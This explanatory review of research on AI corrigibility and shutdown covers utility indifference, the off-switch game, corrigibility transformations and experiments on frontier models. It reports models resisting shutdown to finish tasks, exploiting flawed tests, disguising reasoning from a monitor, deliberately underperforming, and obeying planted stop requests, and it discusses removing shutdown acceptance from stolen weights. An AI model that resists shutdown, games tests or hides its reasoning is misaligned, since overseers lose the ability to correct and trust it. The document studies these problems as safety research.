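Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious remedy, a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses a button, can go wrong in two directions. Suppose the agent earns 10 points from its task if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. It can give up one point of task value to either lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows the expected score of each plan.

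| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is close to what it would have earned by carrying on. That amount changes as the agent's prospects change, so Soares and colleagues examined a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward automatically. If someone presses the button after action a, the agent receives the ordinary shutdown utility plus a correction,

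f(a) = E[task utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a],

where E means the expected value. The two cases are then always worth the same. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and until then it works exactly as if nobody ever would. By that standard, deference costs no competence.

However, the method doesn't make the agent keep itself correctable. If the agent builds machinery, it won't accept even a tiny loss of task value to make the machinery respond to the shutdown button, because the correction compensates the agent for any harm the unresponsive machinery causes after the button is pressed.

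The method can also reward the agent for pressing its own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10.

Soares and colleagues think that better reasoning about cause and effect might solve the coin problem, but they consider the first problem harder. An agent that maintains its own shutdown mechanism must take some time and effort away from its task. They ask how much it should take but don't offer an answer. If the right amount is more than zero, full corrigibility reduces task performance, though the reduction could be very small.

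They also reject relying only on penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that still gains from resisting will look for ways to resist that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They think a good design would remove the incentive to resist.

### Deference from uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives deference from the agent's own aims. In the paper's model, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

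Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Being off is worth 0.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Proposing the action to a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best, and its advantage of 4 is the expected harm that the human would prevent. This requires no added reward for obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could help or harm.

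Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. That is 5 at an error rate of 10%. At 40% it is 2, the same as acting immediately. With these symmetrical payoffs, the robot gains by deferring only if the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess would be. A robot that was 99% sure the action was good would expect 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time.

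This is sometimes the right result. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But it also means a wrongly confident robot will ignore a human who is right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original model to any pattern of beliefs and human error.

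Developers could try to make a robot more deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot more willing to wait for the human but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. So in this model, competence supports deference only up to a point, and any further deference reduces the value the robot produces.

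### When the agent has learned enough

The standard objection to this approach is the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the human's decision gives it information about what the human wants. If it can get the same information another way, it has less reason to keep the off switch working.

In the example above, deferring to a human with a 10% error rate was worth 5. Suppose the robot could first disable its off switch, then study the human's behaviour until it could judge the action with a 5% error rate. That plan is worth 6 − 10 × 0.05 = 5.5, so the robot would choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information.

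This would be harmless if the robot always learned the right lesson from its studies, but its method for working out what people want may be faulty. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would be unsure whether opiates or stimulants worked better and eager to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would treat the programmers' protests as evidence about which drug to use, rather than as a sign that its goal was wrong.

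Uncertainty about what people want isn't a permanent basis for corrigibility, because an agent's incentive to accept correction or shutdown weakens as it becomes more confident in its own judgement. An agent that expects to become confident later may even have a reason to avoid shutdown now. Uncertainty could still be useful while people know much more about their own wishes than the system does.

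Thorstad defends a similar argument for the most serious cases. If people urgently ask a system to stop, their request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and a system that cares about the outcome should take that evidence into account. Thorstad accepts that this won't work for a system that is badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them, but argues that theorists who expect such systems need to justify that expectation.

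### Whether corrigibility can sustain itself

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed another way for competence to support deference. His agent tries to do what its overseer currently wants, and overseers generally want to be able to switch their systems off. The agent therefore shuts down because its overseer wants it to, with no need to balance rewards. It needs only to predict that people object to deception and want the off button to work, which doesn't require a complete account of human values. A more capable agent should predict this better.

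Christiano also argues that such a disposition can be self-correcting. An agent that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants will still know that the overseer would prefer it to be more accurate, so it should help to improve its understanding and build successors that do the same. He describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that systems that start close enough tend to move closer.

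One objection is that some small errors make an agent resist their correction. An agent might support its overseer in everything except plans that would hurt a particular third party. It would then have a reason to keep that exception and perhaps to hide it. Christiano recognises that a learned disposition can fail in unfamiliar situations and doesn't claim that corrigibility protects against this.

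Even if the basin exists, corrigibility could still be separable from competence. An outsider who edited a system's disposition to act on its predictions of what an overseer wants might leave its skill at making those predictions intact. The system's tendency to correct small errors would offer little protection against someone who could change its weights directly.

### Adding deference without losing performance

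*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) presents a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one. The method first lets the agent refuse updates, such as a shutdown or a change of goal, without penalty. It then rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused the update, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose an agent has to reach a target, and the direct route passes a place where it may receive a shutdown request. A detour would prevent the request but take longer. With illustrative values and a bonus of 1, the rewards are:

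| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

The agent now does best by taking the direct route and accepting shutdown. It gains nothing from preventing the request, because its reward is already calculated as if it could have refused. It also chooses each action only for the immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its ability to earn future rewards.

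Hudson proved that this does not reduce performance before the first update request. The proof assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has. It also assumes that interfering with the update system has at least a small disadvantage for the agent, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to avoid it. An extension covers the successors an agent might build, but it assumes that developers already know which actions would create an incorrigible successor.

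On paper, obedience here is almost perfectly separable from competence. The bonus could reward refusal instead, and the agent would then take the same direct route but refuse to shut down. Its competence would not make it more likely to accept shutdown than to refuse it, so anyone able to change the reward and retrain the agent could turn the obedient version into the one that refuses.

Small simulated agents behaved largely as the theory predicted. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and warned them that they would be shut down if a monitor detected that they intended to do this. The models had a way to prevent the shutdown, which they used 73% of the time when the prompt told them to pass the tests, but only 1% of the time when it described the transformed goal instead. Attempts to disguise their reasoning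 also fell, from 17% to 0.1%. The models still exploited the tests about nine times in ten, so they had become more open and easier to stop, but no less willing to cheat. Because the experiment changed only the prompt, it shows that these models can act on such a goal when someone describes it, but it doesn't show that training would reliably give them the goal.

### Having no preference about when to stop

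The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proposes a different solution, proved that under six assumptions about preferences, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome it expects from being shut down. The agent will do neither only if it is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, and any improvement to one of them would end that indifference.

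Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would prefer a long run with ten coins to a long run with five. It would have no preference between either of them and a short run with one coin, even if the ten coins were raised to a thousand. The agent would therefore have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. In training, it gets less reward if it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, so it learns to vary the length at random.

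As Thorstad reports, Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose run lengths almost at random while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But Thorstad points out that comparing the coins collected with the maximum for each length ignores what the agent loses by not choosing the better length. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that picks each equally often will average 50.5, while an ordinary agent will get close to 100. This loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

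The objection is strongest when people want the agent to keep itself running, for example by maintaining equipment over many years. It matters less when the developer decides how long the agent runs, because the agent can still work as well as possible within that time. Hudson is also concerned that these agents would treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown order as certain, and so might prepare for a future that will almost certainly not happen.

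Hudson's method avoids the performance loss in theory but requires a good prediction of what would have happened if the agent had refused an update. Thornley's method requires a simpler disposition but loses some performance. Neither method supports the idea that competence and deference must always conflict.

### Shutdown resistance in current models

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a simple task and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Over more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 interfered between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instructions to allow the shutdown.

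An explicit instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. All three models could therefore comply, and o3 and GPT-5 nearly always did so without being told that the instruction took priority. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the instruction hierarchy gives the system prompt priority.

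These models were in the middle of an assigned task, so they may have been resolving a conflict between instructions rather than trying to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that clearer instructions about how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Thorstad reports that the resistance also disappeared when the two researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after that. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their instructions would work in every environment.

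Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked seven models to respond. The models could check whether the request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time when fixing software bugs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

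The table's first two columns of figures show the percentage of genuine requests that each model failed to follow on the command-line tasks, with and without the signature system. The last column comes from a separate test, also without signatures, in which the researchers planted 32 unauthorised requests, which the model should ignore, in data it was reading.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signatures (%) | Failed to comply, without signatures (%) | Stopped for a planted request (of 32) |
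|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Without signatures, the models that most often obeyed genuine requests to stop also tended to obey planted ones. Accepting correction therefore depends partly on the skill of recognising who has the authority to give it. Fable 5 complied every time in the first column, when it could check who was asking, though it looks rather uncooperative in the second. An edit that made a model stop for everyone would improve its score on genuine requests but also make it easy to sabotage. A similar problem appeared in the sycophancy experiments, where making a model less responsive to users also made it less responsive to reliable sources.

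Uncertainty about authority doesn't explain every failure to comply. In the developer sessions, 61% of these failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models' responses gave unfinished work as the reason, although a stated reason may not be the real cause.

Neither study found a stable relationship between resistance and capability. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiments, the three most capable models resisted most. In Biyani and colleagues' experiments, a 27-billion-parameter open model had the highest average resistance rate, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol almost always complied when they could verify the request. The tests and models differed too much to compare directly, but it seems unlikely that greater capability always brings more resistance.

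### Steering towards acceptance

A few researchers have tried to change such dispositions by intervening inside a model. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the answers labelled as corrigible in an older set of multiple-choice questions. On 50 test prompts, steering with a direction from a linear probe raised the share of corrigible responses by 6 percentage points, and steering with the difference between two averages raised it by 28. Using a sparse autoencoder to remove noise from the data increased these gains to 20 and 30 points, respectively.

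The last improvement, from 28 to 30 points, amounts to one prompt. The steered replies stayed on topic, but Zhao and colleagues didn't report any benchmarks of general ability, so the experiment doesn't show how much competence the model lost, if any. It also tested a model's statements about correction, which may differ from its behavior when someone interrupts its work.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) describes a method for steering a model's choice between stopping a process and keeping it running in imaginary shutdown scenarios. A classifier detected prompts about shutdown. The method then tried up to five steering strengths and kept the weakest one that changed the answer to stopping.

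On new scenarios, the steering changed two of the 84 answers it could have changed. In both scenarios, the model already chose to stop when the two options appeared in the opposite order, so the steering may only have made the model less sensitive to their order. The steering changed none of the 192 answers to unrelated questions, but this is weak evidence of separability because it hardly changed the answers to the shutdown questions either.

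Both studies tried to make models accept correction. Neither started with a model that reliably accepted shutdown and tried to remove that tendency, so there is no direct counterpart to the experiments that removed refusal from chat models.

### What separability would imply

If acceptance of shutdown can be removed without making a model less capable, someone who stole the model's weights could remove it and keep a capable system, as people already do with refusal in open models. Later training could also weaken it by accident. This risk may be greater for models trained to complete long tasks, because training that rewards finishing doesn't reward stopping halfway.

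Theft would be a problem even if nobody could remove corrigibility, because a thief could find it easier to give new goals to a corrigible model than to one that resists change. Hudson warns that corrigibility could let someone change a system's goals to serve private interests, so developers must decide who may send updates. A signature check on updates would help only while the thief lacked the key and couldn't alter the check itself.

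If developers can make models accept correction, they have little excuse for not doing so. Models need little training to learn to obey higher-ranked instructions, which suggests that at least the simplest form of accepting correction, stopping when an authorised person asks, needn't be much of a burden. This is weaker evidence about the other requirements that Soares and colleagues set out, such as repairing a broken safety measure or building only corrigible successors, which could take real effort away from a task.

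The disposition would also have to hold in situations that training didn't cover. Krakovna and Kramar built a formal model in which most of the goals consistent with an agent's training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that training places no constraints on behaviour in new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible, since current models learn general features and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Biyani and colleagues' results suggest that models do generalise, but unevenly. Qwen failed to comply with 0.9% of requests when fixing bugs and 11.7% of the same requests on command-line tasks.

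A disposition that is easy to install may still be hard to remove. Giving models several routes to refusal made refusal harder to remove with little loss on benchmarks, and a similar method might work for accepting correction. Locking in refusals makes a model harder to fix if it refuses the wrong things, whereas locking in acceptance of correction would preserve the developer's ability to change everything else. It would become dangerous, however, if the wrong people gained control of the channel authorised to correct the model.

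### Whether refusal is a good guide

Almost all the evidence about removing such behaviors comes from refusal, where a model declines a request, such as one for help with malware. Accepting shutdown is different because the model complies with a request, even though this means abandoning its task. If the same mechanism also produces refusals of shutdown requests, removing refusal might make a model more willing to stop.

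No experiment so far shows that refusing users and accepting correction or shutdown share a mechanism. Davaripour notes that finding a refusal direction doesn't establish any connection with choices about shutdown. Some indirect evidence suggests the two dispositions are at least partly separate. Models that had lost their safety-refusal direction could still refuse when told to, so obeying a developer doesn't depend entirely on the mechanism for refusing users.

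Other results suggest that removing refusal can have wider effects. When a high arithmetic score threatened its goal, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly more often than the ordinary version. This behavior is closer to resisting correction than to answering harmful requests. But developers made that version by training, which can change many dispositions at once, so the result doesn't show that refusal and corrigibility share a mechanism.

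Experiments on the instruction hierarchy are probably a better guide to how models respond to correction and shutdown than experiments on refusal. An order to stop during a task conflicts with the instruction to do the task, and the model has to recognise which one has more authority. The comparison is still limited, because a probe that predicted which instruction the model would follow in one kind of conflict often failed in another.

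A fairly simple, direct test would be to take an open model that usually accepts verified shutdown requests, remove its refusal direction, and repeat the ShutdownMod tests alongside ordinary benchmarks. Researchers would also need to remove a random direction of matched strength as a control. They could then look for an edit that suppresses acceptance of shutdown and check whether refusals survive. The tests should include planted requests, because a model that had merely become more compliant would stop for those too.
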